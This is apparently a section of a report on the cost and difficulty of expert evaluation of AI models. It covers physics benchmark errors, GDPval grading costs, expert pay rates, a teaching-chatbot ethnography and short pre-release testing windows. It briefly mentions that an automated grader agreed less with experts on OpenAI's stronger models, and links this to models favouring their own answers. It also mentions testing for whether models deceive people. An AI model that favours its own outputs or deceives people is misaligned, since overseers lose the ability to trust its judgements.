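Other physics benchmarks have similar problems on a larger scale. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked professors and graduate researchers to examine apparent model failures on six of these benchmarks. On the three that drew on published exercises and exams, the physicists examined 152 cases and attributed only four to errors by the model. The other 148 came from flawed questions, wrong reference solutions or faulty automatic grading. One grading program gave a model no credit for P/(3√6) because the stored answer was √6P/18,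 an equivalent expression.

Benchmarks written by specialists also contained errors. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the theory of solids and liquids, the physicists repaired 29 questions and discarded one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87% under the same grading method.

The physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Faulty questions will be concentrated among a strong model's failures, so the figure of 148 out of 152 does not mean that nearly all the questions in the full set were bad. Because they saw only failures, the physicists also could not catch an error in the answer key if the model had given the same wrong answer.

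Experts are still needed for calculations, since in both studies it took physicists to establish who was right, but developers should use their time differently. A developer can have an expert write the answers, run a strong model on the same problems, and ask the expert to recheck any answers that differ, without assuming the model is wrong. This costs far less than having a second expert solve every problem, but it won't catch errors that the expert and the model share.

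The same approach should work for well-defined calculations in other fields, such as a drug dose based on body weight, a filing deadline or the load on a beam. It works because both sides can show their steps and a third person can check them, although the evidence so far comes from physics.

Many of the judgements earlier in this section can't be checked by redoing a derivation. If a model prefers a thorough explanation of a disorder and a psychologist prefers a short one, the model might be right. A model with better judgement than its graders would often disagree with them, and each disagreement would lower its agreement rate. So neither low nor high agreement with experts can prove how good a model's judgement is.

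Evidence could settle some of these disputes. Researchers could test which explanation patients understood, or follow up on whether they sought treatment, but that takes much longer than checking an equation. Other disputes depend on what a profession values. Even in physics, Chandra and colleagues found that models asked to propose new problems focused on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. They admit that they can't quantify this impression and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

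## What does expert review cost?

When a developer wants experts to grade a model's answers, the bill is six numbers multiplied together:

cost = tasks × models × samples per task × graders per sample × hours per judgement × hourly rate

A sample is one attempt by a model at one task. Models answer differently from one attempt to the next, so developers often collect several samples to avoid relying on an unusually good or bad one.

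Suppose a developer tests two chatbots on 100 questions, collects one answer to each question from each chatbot, and asks three doctors to grade every answer. The doctors make 600 judgements in total. At ten minutes per judgement and $100 an hour, that takes 100 hours and costs $10,000. Adding a third chatbot raises the cost to $15,000, and collecting a second answer to each question from every chatbot doubles that to $30,000, three times the original cost.

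The formula covers grading only. The developer also has to recruit the experts and pay them to write questions and reference answers.

### GDPval, where grading one model takes about 2,000 hours

OpenAI has described one of its large expert evaluations in enough detail to apply the formula to it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. The occupations come from nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product.

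Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work a professional would hand back, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file.

OpenAI needed a lot of expert time before it tested any model. It accepted fewer than one in ten applicants, who had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Each task then went through about five human reviews, or about 6,600 reviews for all 1,320 tasks. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements, a specialist checked that it was realistic and possible to complete, and another reviewer worked with the writer until it was good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues don't say how long a review took, but if each took an hour, the reviews would have taken about 6,600 hours.

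A professional would need an average of 8.6 hours to complete one of the tasks, and that time is worth about $391 at median US wages. The full set would take roughly 11,400 hours, worth about $517,000. OpenAI may have paid less, because the professionals drew on work they had done in their jobs and may not have had to redo all of it.

For the grading, OpenAI used 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. It ran each model three times on every task, and three experts compared each result with the human professional's work, without being told which was which. For one model, the number of comparisons is therefore:

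220 tasks × 1 model × 3 samples × 3 graders = 1,980 comparisons

A comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model takes roughly 2,000 expert-hours, about a year of full-time work for one person. The total could be about 3,600 hours if every comparison took 109 minutes, the average for the first time an expert graded a particular task. Later comparisons on the same task were probably quicker, because the expert had already read the request and the files.

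The paper publishes no figure for spending. The prices below use round hourly rates for illustration:

| Hourly rate | 1,980 comparisons at 60 minutes | 1,980 comparisons at 109 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $99,000 | $180,000 |
| $100 | $198,000 | $360,000 |
| $200 | $396,000 | $719,000 |

The lowest rate is close to the average of about $47 an hour in Patwardhan and colleagues' paper. They multiplied the time for a first comparison by the median US wage in each occupation and got an average cost of $86 per comparison. They note that people with this much experience would probably cost more.

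OpenAI tested seven models, which would take 13,860 comparisons if the experts made each one separately. But the experts could rank two or more outputs in one sitting, and if they ranked all seven models' outputs for a task together, 1,980 sittings would be enough, although each would take longer. The total for all seven models could therefore be anywhere from a few thousand hours to well over 14,000.

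Spreading the same 1,980 comparisons over more tasks would give a more precise overall score. But a new task needs a professional to write it and several others to review it, while another comparison on an existing task takes an hour or two. It therefore makes sense for developers to reuse good tasks they have already paid for.

Because of the expense, OpenAI trained an automated grader, based on its GPT-5 model, to make the same comparisons. The grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The scoring method makes both figures higher than they might otherwise be. Two graders scored a full point for reaching the same verdict and half a point if only one of them called a tie, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Measured from that floor, the automated grader got at most about three-quarters of the way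 to the level of agreement between experts.

The grader also agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. This is a serious weakness because a developer most needs a reliable grader for its own best model. High agreement is easier to achieve on weak models, since the human's work is usually better and a grader can often detect this.

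OpenAI also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not reliably handle them, for example because they needed internet access or software that the grader couldn't run. At nine comparisons per task, experts would still need to make 108 comparisons for each model to cover those 12 tasks. OpenAI made the grader available to other researchers, but the paper recommends human experts.

### What an hour of an expert's time costs

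Developers often find experts through platforms that recruit contractors for AI work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects the hourly pay in those platforms' public job adverts. On 4 December 2026 it counted 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate. For each field, the table shows the median rate at the lowest-paying and highest-paying platforms over the previous four weeks:

| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | Platforms compared |
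|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | 15 |
| Law | $20 | $141 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | 17 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | 18 |

Location accounts for some of these gaps. In AITraining.jobs' combined data on law, medicine and finance roles in all countries, the median advertised rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $12 at Welo Data, a 25-fold difference. Among roles open to US residents, the lowest median was $24, at Volga Partners, which reduced the difference to 12.5-fold.

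Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what the jobs require. Jobs for nurses and for heart surgeons both count as medicine, and checking whether a form is complete pays less than writing a difficult case. For maths and science roles open to US residents, the median was $90 an hour across all platforms but ranged from $37 to at least $114 on individual platforms.

These are advertised rates, so they don't show how many people the platforms hired at that pay or how many hours of work those people got. A platform presumably charges the developer more per hour than it pays the expert, because it has to cover its own recruitment, checking and profit. The figures cover only four weeks, so they can't show whether pay is rising or falling.

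Pay in research projects outside the United States can be much lower. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) paid two people with master's degrees in law $15 an hour to help build a test of legal advice in China. *KoBLEX* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) paid Korean law graduates and students about 40,000 won ($30) an hour to revise and rate legal questions. The paper says this rate was roughly four times the Korean minimum wage and was set to attract good people.

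A developer can't simply move the work to wherever pay is lowest, because expertise can be specific to a country. Someone trained in Chinese law may be well qualified to review answers about a Chinese contract dispute, but not about a tenancy in Ohio. Medical knowledge applies more widely, but drug names, guidelines and emergency numbers still differ between countries.

### How small projects keep the bill down

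Adapting a medical benchmark to another country can cost a few thousand dollars. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 80 conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench for Japan, replacing foreign ambulance numbers, medicines and treatment guidelines and changing the scoring criteria to match.

The project planned one hour of physician time per case, with 30 minutes for a specialist to revise it and 15 minutes for each of two other physicians to review it. The physicians received about 860,000 yen in total for roughly 80 hours of work, or about 10,750 yen an hour (around $70 at 150 yen to the dollar). Using commercial models to answer the questions and grade the answers cost $60 in total at list prices, so the physicians cost nearly a hundred times as much.

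Hisada and colleagues kept the physicians' hours low by giving them drafts to correct. A language model drafted Japanese versions of existing conversations and criteria, and specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch.

But the schedule was tight. Each reviewer had 15 minutes per case to work through about 13 criteria and grade a model's answer against them, which left just over a minute per criterion for both tasks. The hours are planned rather than recorded. If the physicians took longer, they earned less per hour and the work needed more expert time than budgeted.

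The legal projects also worked quickly. Zhang and colleagues list the *LexPilot* hours task by task:

| Work by each of the two legal experts | Hours |
|---|---|
| Reviewing 800 practice consultations written by students | 15 |
| Drafting model consultations for 36 types of case | 7 |
| Checking and correcting material from 216 court cases | 12 |
| Grading 300 model outputs | 5 |
| Preparing and checking tests of a simulated client | 10 |

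Together the two experts worked 98 hours and earned $1,470. Sixteen undergraduates earned another $560 at $7 an hour, bringing the total to $2,030.

Experts spent little time on each item. The experts had an average of 3 minutes 20 seconds per court case to check the facts that a model had extracted, compare two written consultations with the judgment, correct any mistakes and remove personal details. They graded one model output a minute. In the Korean project, 80 items took an estimated two and a half hours, or just under two minutes each.

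By contrast, building *PLawBench* took an average of three hours per item, or about 2,550 hours for all 850 items. The work would cost about $38,000 at the *LexPilot* rate of $15 an hour, but about $360,000 at $141 an hour, the highest platform median for law.

Across these projects, the time per judgement varies even more than the pay. A *LexPilot* expert spent a minute grading an output, while a GDPval expert spent 109 minutes on a first comparison, more than a hundred times as long. The widest gap between advertised rates was 25-fold. A developer who budgets from the hourly rate alone could therefore badly misjudge the total cost, and a review may have cost little because it took little time.

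Projects can also save money by using less experienced people. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2025) built a bank of questions from Chinese university exams. The project paid 38 experts a total of $48,700 to annotate and clean the data, and spread each person's work over 30 to 60 days to prevent mistakes from tiredness. The paper's main text describes more than 30 of the people who screened the questions as graduate students.

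Two annotators reviewed each question, and 78,009 questions were kept, so the payment was at most about 31 cents per review. The paper doesn't give the hours, but at $15 an hour, 31 cents pays for about 75 seconds. That may be enough time for a graduate student to spot a mistake in an exam question in their own subject, particularly when the question comes with an answer, but it would not be enough to assess a treatment plan.

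*LLMEval-Fair* spent another $10,000 on 18 people who graded models' answers, to check whether its automated judge agreed with them. Running the models cost more than $5,000, and people again accounted for most of the budget, even at these rates.

A project with a large dataset can reserve its most thorough expert review for the part where mistakes matter most. A bad benchmark question does much more harm than a single bad training example. In *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), licensed physicians checked all 795 samples in a medical benchmark. For the training set of about 50,000 examples, medical professionals corrected scoring guides in batches of 500, and the researchers fed the corrections back to the model that was writing the rest.

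Developers can also reduce the cost by having experts review only some of their models. Physicians evaluated only the larger models in Aloe, a family of open medical models, because of cost. This is reasonable, but smaller models are cheaper to run, so a clinic with little money may end up using one that no physician has assessed.

### Reviewing answers while people use them

A developer decides how many answers experts will grade before release, but afterward the number of answers depends on how many people use the product. If an expert has to check every answer, paying for those checks can use up most of the savings from using a model.

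GDPval includes a useful calculation of this. A professional needed an average of 404 minutes to do one of the 220 tasks, but only 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose the professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is:

time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the task

Here w is the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues used the share on which graders preferred the model's work to the professional's, which was 39% for GPT-5. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so the expected time was 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Using it saved only about 11% of the professional's time, even though it produced its work 90 times as fast.

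A weaker model could make the job slower. Running the model and reviewing its work takes about 113 minutes, or 28% of the time a professional needs to do the task without it. If the model's work is good enough on fewer than 28% of tasks, the professional loses time by trying it. GPT-4o succeeded on only 12.5%.

The calculation somewhat understates the speedup, because it counts model output that is only as good as the human's as a failure and assumes that the professional never gets faster at reviewing. Newer models would also do better than GPT-5. But even a model that always succeeded would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast, because someone would still spend 109 minutes checking each result.

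Skipping the review would save the most time, but the calculation doesn't account for disastrous mistakes. Other experts rated about 3% of the work on which GPT-5 had lost to the human as catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

The gap between producing and checking is even wider for short answers. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) used questions that 101 community health workers in Rwanda submitted about the kinds of patients they see. Doctors, nurses and five language models answered the questions, and six senior doctors rated a sample of the answers on 11 points, including accuracy, possible harm and understanding of local conditions.

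A model's answer in English cost about a third of a cent. A general practitioner received $5.43 to write one and a nurse $3.80, while a senior doctor received $9.17 for each question-and-answer pair reviewed. So a review cost roughly 2,600 times as much as the model's answer, and more than paying a general practitioner to write the answer. But the reviews were unusually thorough. Two doctors scored each answer separately, then met to discuss any scores that differed by more than one point out of five.

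Rutunda and colleagues used these payments to estimate what it would cost to check answers across the whole country. They assumed that routine checking would cost only a tenth as much as it did in the study:

1. A tenth of $9.17 is about $0.92 per answer.
2. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asks one question every working day, checking the answers costs 60,000 × $0.917, or about $55,000 a day.
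3. Over 240 working days, that comes to about $13.2 million a year.

The paper gives the total as over $13 million but doesn't state the number of working days, so the 240 used here is an assumption that fits that total. The same sum would pay for full-price assessments of one answer in ten. Follow-up questions would add to the cost.

The estimate depends on whether the doctors received $9.17 for each answer or for each set of six, which the paper doesn't make clear. They assessed six answers to each question, one from a clinician and five from models. If $9.17 covered all six, the yearly cost falls to about $2.2 million. A permanent service might also be able to pay doctors less than the study did, but it would have to pay for managers, software and training too.

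Rutunda and colleagues conclude that human review is unsustainable for overseeing such a system and call for automated checks. In their results, the senior doctors rated all five models above the local clinicians, which is another reason to doubt that doctors should check every answer. A health service that could afford $13 million might therefore help patients more by spending it on staff or medicines.

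Checking a fixed number of answers is far cheaper than checking a fixed share of them. At the full $9.17 per answer, assessing 1,000 randomly chosen answers a month would cost about $110,000 a year, however many questions the health workers asked. If 2% of the system's answers were dangerous, a typical month's sample would put the rate between 1% and 3%, which is precise enough to notice if the rate doubled.

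But a sample that size protects very few patients directly. At 60,000 questions a day, a 2% rate of dangerous answers would mean about 288,000 a year, and the doctors would see around 240 of them.

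## What happened when one team tried to bring experts in?

A team that wants expert review may still end up with very little of it, and a budget showing what the review would cost doesn't explain why. The closest view of the decisions involved comes from Szymanski and colleagues, who placed a researcher for 12 weeks with three developers building a teaching chatbot at a private US university in the summer of 2025. The researcher observed the team's work for 70.8 hours, had access to its messages, and interviewed the developers and several of the experts.

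The developers wanted the chatbot to advise university teachers on problems such as students who don't take part in class. Their domain experts were consultants at the university's teaching centre, who already gave this kind of advice in person. A scholar at the centre set the project's goals and met the developers every week. Most teams don't have experts this close or this willing to help, and would probably find it harder to involve them.

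The researcher was a colleague of the developers and also led the analysis, so the account may be more favorable to them than an outsider's would be. But an outsider would have missed many of the informal discussions in which the team changed course.

### From real consultations to synthetic ones

The developers first wanted gold-standard conversations that showed how a good consultant helps a teacher think through a problem. They planned to fine-tune the chatbot on these conversations and use them as a reference when evaluating it. The centre held consultations every day, so recording some was the obvious way to get them.

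They dropped that plan because recording might have harmed the service. Faculty members sometimes come to the centre feeling vulnerable, and one consultant stressed that faculty need to get help without putting their careers at risk. A recording could have made them less frank or kept them away altogether. The centre would also have needed to get consent, and its staff saw no direct benefit.

The developers staged consultations. Team members and other people with teaching experience brought problems to a consultant and recorded the conversations. Scheduling limited the number of participants to four, and the transcripts needed a lot of editing because they were full of false starts and filler. People also talk to a consultant differently from how they type to a chatbot.

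In the third attempt, the developers reversed the roles by building a simulator in which a language model played a teacher with a problem and the expert typed replies as if in a consultation. Eighteen paid experts used it whenever it suited them and produced more than 130 dialogues.

*SIMINSTRUCT* (Chen, Molnar and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the same simulator. Neither paper names the other, but both mention 18 experts and four recorded sessions. Chen and colleagues report 123 dialogues, which they estimate took 5 to 20 minutes each, and they paid $50 an hour. That comes to roughly 10 to 41 expert-hours, or $500 to $2,050.

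The experts mainly criticized the simulated teachers for being too agreeable. Real teachers push back on suggestions, but the model kept accepting them, even though its instructions described turning down between one and four as normal. Experts can't show a chatbot in training how to handle objections if the simulated teachers never raise any.

The developers tested the simulator mainly by having a language model score the simulated teachers against criteria that team members had written. Chen and colleagues report an average score of 2.80 out of 3 for the simulated teachers, compared with 3 for the four recorded sessions. These scores are weak evidence of realism because the criteria covered the relevance, depth, context and range of the teachers' questions, and a simulated teacher who agreed with everything could still get full marks. The recordings may also have been a poor standard for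 realism if they were the staged ones.

This weakness is common. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues write in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* that many projects train and test AI tutors on simulated students, but few researchers have measured how good the simulations are.

The developers then decided that 130 dialogues were too few and too similar for fine-tuning, so they used a language model to write more. They gave the model three expert dialogues at a time and had it write a new one in the same style about a different question, according to Chen and colleagues. The developers discarded only the dialogues in the wrong format, which left 1,415 synthetic ones.

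The team was short of time, so it tested only the model it had trained on the synthetic dialogues and didn't evaluate the dialogues directly. Money was probably not the obstacle. If an expert needed ten minutes to read and mark each dialogue, checking 50 would have taken just over eight hours and cost about $420 at the same rate.

### Who wrote the criteria, and who applied them

The team needed criteria that a language model could use to judge the chatbot's advice. The developers drafted some from guidance they found online, but thought they were too generic. The project manager guessed that the draft deserved six out of ten and that experts could raise it to nine.

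The team held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, for a total of nine expert-hours. The project manager thought experts would focus on the task only if they set aside time for it together. The experts first heard how a model judge works and edited the draft criteria. Then they compared the judge's ratings of some chatbot answers with their own views and tried the chatbot themselves.

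In an example from Chen and colleagues, one criterion was whether the adviser had directly answered the teacher's question. Every group of experts rejected it because good advisers often redirect a question or ask one in return. The chatbot could have lost marks for doing the same.

Most of the other changes were small. When the experts disagreed with the judge, they could reword a criterion, but they couldn't run the judge again to see whether the new wording helped, which one of them asked to be able to do. *EvalAssist* (2025), a tool presented at a workshop that April, already let people test and refine criteria before applying them to a large set of outputs. It might not have solved the problem, though, since Chen and colleagues found that the judge still disagreed with experts after several rounds of revision.

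The team also asked experts to grade the chatbot's answers so it could compare their grades with the judge's. For each answer, an expert had to read the whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, give a score and justify it. The team gave up on this grading because it was too tedious.

*Bridging the AI Adoption Gap* (Chen, Metoyer and colleagues, 2025) describes what looks like the first phase of the project. The researchers asked ten experts to rate 40 answers on four qualities each. They estimated that this would take 20 minutes, which allows 30 seconds to read each answer and rate it four times. Only five of the ten experts finished, and the researchers blamed lack of time.

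The developers took over the grading because they thought the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria. They also used the model judge, and rewrote its instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' assessments and their own. The technical lead noticed that adding something else to the instructions could change the scores.

This made the evaluation partly circular. The developers were standing in for the experts, so a judge could agree with the developers without applying an expert's standard. Checking for this would have required experts to grade a calibration sample, and the team had just abandoned expert grading.

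### How the experts saw it

The workshops confused some of the experts. They had to judge the criteria that a model would use to judge a chatbot, but kept judging the chatbot itself. One said it took a while to work out "what we were actually evaluating". Another found the session intense and would have liked to see the criteria beforehand, to have time to connect them with consulting work.

One expert found the simulator tiring and suggested speaking instead of typing. This expert could manage only two or three dialogues at a time because the problems started to repeat. Eighteen experts produced about seven dialogues each, which might have taken three sittings at that pace. The same expert looked for more unusual problems to stay interested. If others did too, the data may contain too few of the ordinary problems that teachers bring most often.

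The *SIMINSTRUCT* paper is more positive, reporting that most of the experts who answered a survey found the task realistic and engaging. Both accounts could be true, since a task can be interesting for the first two dialogues and dull by the seventh. But the survey came from the people who built the tool, so some experts may have given favorable answers to be polite.

Some experts were uneasy about handing over their methods. One described "giving it all my tips and tricks" and joked that the developers were after the expert's job. Most were confident that a chatbot couldn't replace them, because their work also depends on confidentiality, trust and professional judgement.

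The experts took part anyway, partly for the pay and partly out of curiosity about AI. One wanted to be able to recommend the chatbot to faculty members and vouch for its designers. Another, a self-described sceptic, thought the project needed people with doubts. They trusted the project partly because colleagues at their own university ran it, and would have been less willing to help a commercial one.

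The evidence for these reactions is thin. One person, whom Szymanski and colleagues call Domain Expert 3, supplied the quotations about fatigue and giving away methods, and most of those about trusting the university. The interviews also covered only people who had agreed to take part. Consultants who refused might have had stronger objections, and experts elsewhere may be more reluctant when a company owns the product.

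### How the substitutions added up

Each decision was reasonable when the team made it. Protecting confidential consultations was more important than getting good training data, and a simulator was a sensible way to work around experts' schedules. Letting developers grade may have seemed better than having tired experts do it badly.

Together, though, the decisions changed what the experts were for. Combining the two accounts gives a rough idea of where their time went:

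| Activity | Estimated expert-hours | Experts' role |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues with simulated teachers | 10–41 | Supplying data |
| Workshops on the criteria | 9–12 | Supplying standards for the judge |
| Grading the chatbot's answers | Not reported; the team stopped | Judging outputs |
| Weekly meetings with the centre's scholar | Up to 21 | Having a say in decisions |

The workshop figure is a range because the accounts differ, since the *SIMINSTRUCT* paper describes two-hour sessions. The last row assumes the scholar attended both of the team's weekly meetings, which lasted 30 and 75 minutes, for all 12 weeks.

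The consultants were also judges at first, but they ended up mainly supplying material. Their criteria still shaped how the team measured the chatbot. The scholar had a say in decisions throughout, but one person can't represent the varied views the team had sought for its workshops.

More seriously, the team often used one substitute to check another. A model judge assessed the simulated teachers, and then developers and a model judge assessed the chatbot trained on the synthetic dialogues. An expert grading the chatbot's answers might have noticed if the simulated teachers' agreeableness had carried over into the synthetic dialogues and then into the chatbot. The experts tried the chatbot in the workshops, but they were there to improve the criteria and had little time to look for such faults.

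The shift may have been less improvised than it appears. *Bridging the AI Adoption Gap* had already announced plans for a simulator in March 2025, and two senior experts worked with the *SIMINSTRUCT* team on its simulator from January to June. If these papers describe the same project, the simulator was planned before the researcher arrived, and the failed recordings only made it more urgent.

### Did the chatbot get worse?

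The ethnography doesn't show whether quality suffered, because Szymanski and colleagues studied how the team worked and didn't measure quality. They also stopped observing before the chatbot went into use.

In Chen and colleagues' *SIMINSTRUCT* paper, two people rated dialogues without being told which model had produced them, and scored the fine-tuned model above GPT-4o on all four criteria. The largest gap was in prompting teachers to reflect, where the fine-tuned model averaged 2.67 out of 3 and GPT-4o averaged 1.76. But the paper doesn't describe the raters as teaching experts, and they rated 220 dialogues in five hours, or about 80 seconds each. The comparison also can't show whether more expert involvement in training would have produced an even better model.

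*Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (Chen, Molnar and colleagues, 2025) describes a related chatbot from the same university, trained entirely on synthetic conversations based on two popular books about teaching. This time experts, including the books' authors, reviewed the conversations in three rounds of 50. They saw only a small share of the data, which contained more than 400,000 exchanges, but they were able to find recurring faults before training.

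Teaching experts then rated 200 conversations for *TeachingCoach* (Molnar, Chawla and colleagues, 2026). They scored the fine-tuned chatbot above GPT-4o on all four criteria, including 2.59 against 1.68 for encouraging reflection. But when 41 university teachers tried the chatbot and a general OpenAI model, 21 preferred the general model, which gave them more suggestions and responded faster, and 13 preferred the fine-tuned one. However, 18 credited the fine-tuned chatbot with what they had learned, while 13 credited the general model.

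A team that relied only on users' preferences would therefore probably have chosen the general model. The experts valued reflection, which users often found slow even when they thought it had taught them something. Neither study measured whether anyone's teaching improved, so it is still unknown whether the experts were right.

### Three lessons and what they would take

Szymanski and colleagues draw three lessons from the project. None has been tested, and some would require more of a team than others.

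The first is to give experts flexible tools that capture their reasoning as well as their answers. A typed reply shows what a consultant advised, but not which suggestions they rejected. Szymanski and colleagues propose asking experts to think aloud or demonstrate how they work. This would produce more detailed material, but also the messy transcripts that had discouraged the developers from using recordings.

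The second lesson is to teach experts enough about AI to understand the task, and to recognise that their role is changing as they help train and evaluate systems. The team could easily have sent out the criteria a few days early and begun with a worked example, since the experts understood the judge much better once they saw its scores alongside its explanations. Letting them rerun the judge during the workshop would have taken more preparation, but it would have shown them which of their edits worked.

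The third is to tell experts how a project will use their knowledge. Szymanski and colleagues suggest consent forms that distinguish training from evaluation and deployment, agreements that limit reuse, and credit or a share of rights for experts whose work has lasting value. They also recommend regular expert reviews, including reviews of synthetic data. In this project, such reviews would probably have improved quality the most, because experts could have caught mistakes before the next stage built on them.

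Consent also becomes harder to withdraw once an expert's material has been used. The project used the experts' material within the terms they had approved, but each dialogue could serve as a model for many synthetic ones. An expert who later had second thoughts could have asked the team to delete the original dialogue, but removing its influence would have meant tracing every synthetic dialogue based on it and retraining the chatbot.

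## Why does money not remove the obstacles?

The teaching chatbot team could pay its experts and worked at the same university, yet it got very little expert grading. Other projects have had similar trouble. There is good evidence that experts lack free time, that confidentiality prevents them from seeing records and unreleased models, and that developers rely on automatic scores. Employers' rules and fear of replacement are also plausible obstacles, but there is much less evidence for them.

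### Experts have other jobs

Experts may have very little time to help build a tool. The 23 inpatient social workers at a public hospital in San Francisco spent more than 300 hours a week, or about 13 hours each, reading patients' records to find out who needed help with housing, food or transport. The hospital asked a team of data scientists to build a tool that would summarise the records. *When the Domain Expert Has No Time*, by Kothari, Vossler and colleagues, reports that the social workers could meet the team for only one hour every few weeks and answer occasional emails. They were too busy to do more, although the tool might have saved them several hours a week.

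A physician needs about 35 hours to compare 1,000 pairs of answers. At one hour every three weeks, this would take about two years.

A bigger budget could have paid for temporary staff to free up the social workers, but the hospital was already short of staff, and the replacements would have needed the same skills. Hiring outside social workers as advisers would have been easier, though they might not have known the local services or how the hospital worked. The data scientists considered learning from social work textbooks but found a wide gap between the theory and what happens in a hospital.

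Kothari and colleagues instead recruited clinicians and clinical researchers who knew some data science and had more time. These recruits answered most of the data scientists' questions and left only the hardest for the social workers. This worked for most of the 15 kinds of information in the summary, but not for interpersonal violence, which required professional judgement that only the social workers had. The social workers had no time to check the tool's results, so the team changed the tool to report a broader category instead, "safety concerns", which everyone could recognise.

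Paid experts with more time may still need weeks of preparation. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models plan experiments in AI research, so its domain experts were AI researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and had at least two of them attempt each of eight tasks. They then judged the models against the best human attempt at each task.

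Before starting, each researcher was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the task's field and writing a short literature review. Together they spent between 96 and 384 hours on this before anyone produced a result. At Jaffe and Sherburn's rate of $119 an hour for the researchers' time, that would cost about $11,000 to $46,000. The preparation was probably worthwhile, because a model looks better than it should if the experts it competes with are out of practice.

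The attempts themselves cost an average of $9,123, nearly all of it for the researchers' time, which implies up to 77 hours each. To do that in one stretch, an expert would need about two weeks off work. At eight hours a week, it would take nearly ten weeks.

Some of these steps also have to happen in order. Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of 30 hours designing and building each task, then put it through three rounds of checks before any expert attempted it. Hiring more experts wouldn't have shortened that stage, and having them start earlier would have risked wasting their work if the task later changed.

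### New models arrive every few weeks

The delay matters because models change quickly. According to *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, and Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 followed at intervals of 42, 57 and 60 days. If it took three months to recruit and train a panel and complete the grading, the panel's report on any of the first three models would have come out after the next model's release.

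A company that builds a product on someone else's model can often keep using the old version while experts grade the new one. The company that makes the model has to delay the release if it waits for the experts.

TasteVal's results suggest that an expert standard can become outdated quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing a model needed to match the best expert's result with how much the expert used. A model that needed half as much scored 2, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3. Among the leading models, this score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 5 months.

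Once a model beats the expert's best result, this measure shows only how quickly the model reached that result, not how far it went beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared the newest models with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, and converted the scores. The expert results were thus already insufficient on their own in the paper that introduced them. They should last longer as a standard for the quality of the final result, which has doubled only about every 15 months.

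Outside testers usually get much less than three months with a model before its release. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and testers had published up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and the blogger checked only some of the entries, so individual figures may be wrong. The list also leaves out the many models for which nobody published a period. The table shows some of its entries, along with two later ones from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models:

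| Model | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
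| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days for testing appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers. GPT-5, which METR could first access four weeks before release, is the only model in the table that comes close. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar range, from no access before release to more than 20 business days.

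Outside testers may not give an assessment if they have too little time before a model's release. Apollo Research, a company that tests whether models deceive people, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's release. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it wanted would have taken significant time.

These testers mainly look for dangerous abilities, and much of their testing runs automatically. Comparable figures for doctors or lawyers are hard to find, but people who have to read each answer will struggle even more with a short window. The time they need is:

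weeks = expert-hours ÷ (number of experts × hours each can give per week)

Grading one model on GDPval takes about 2,000 expert-hours. If each expert can spare four hours a week, finishing within ten business days requires 250 experts. Recruiting a new panel of that size would mean screening more than 2,500 people at OpenAI's acceptance rate of fewer than one applicant in ten.

Developers can do much of the work, such as recruiting people and writing questions, before the model is ready. But tests prepared in advance can turn out to be too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't establish the upper limit of what the model could do. METR would have needed more hard tasks, and extra money at that point would probably not have produced them before the release.

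Testers can also start earlier, on an unfinished version, but the model can then change before release. METR (2026), for example, tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations to 23 September, 47 days before the release on 9 November.

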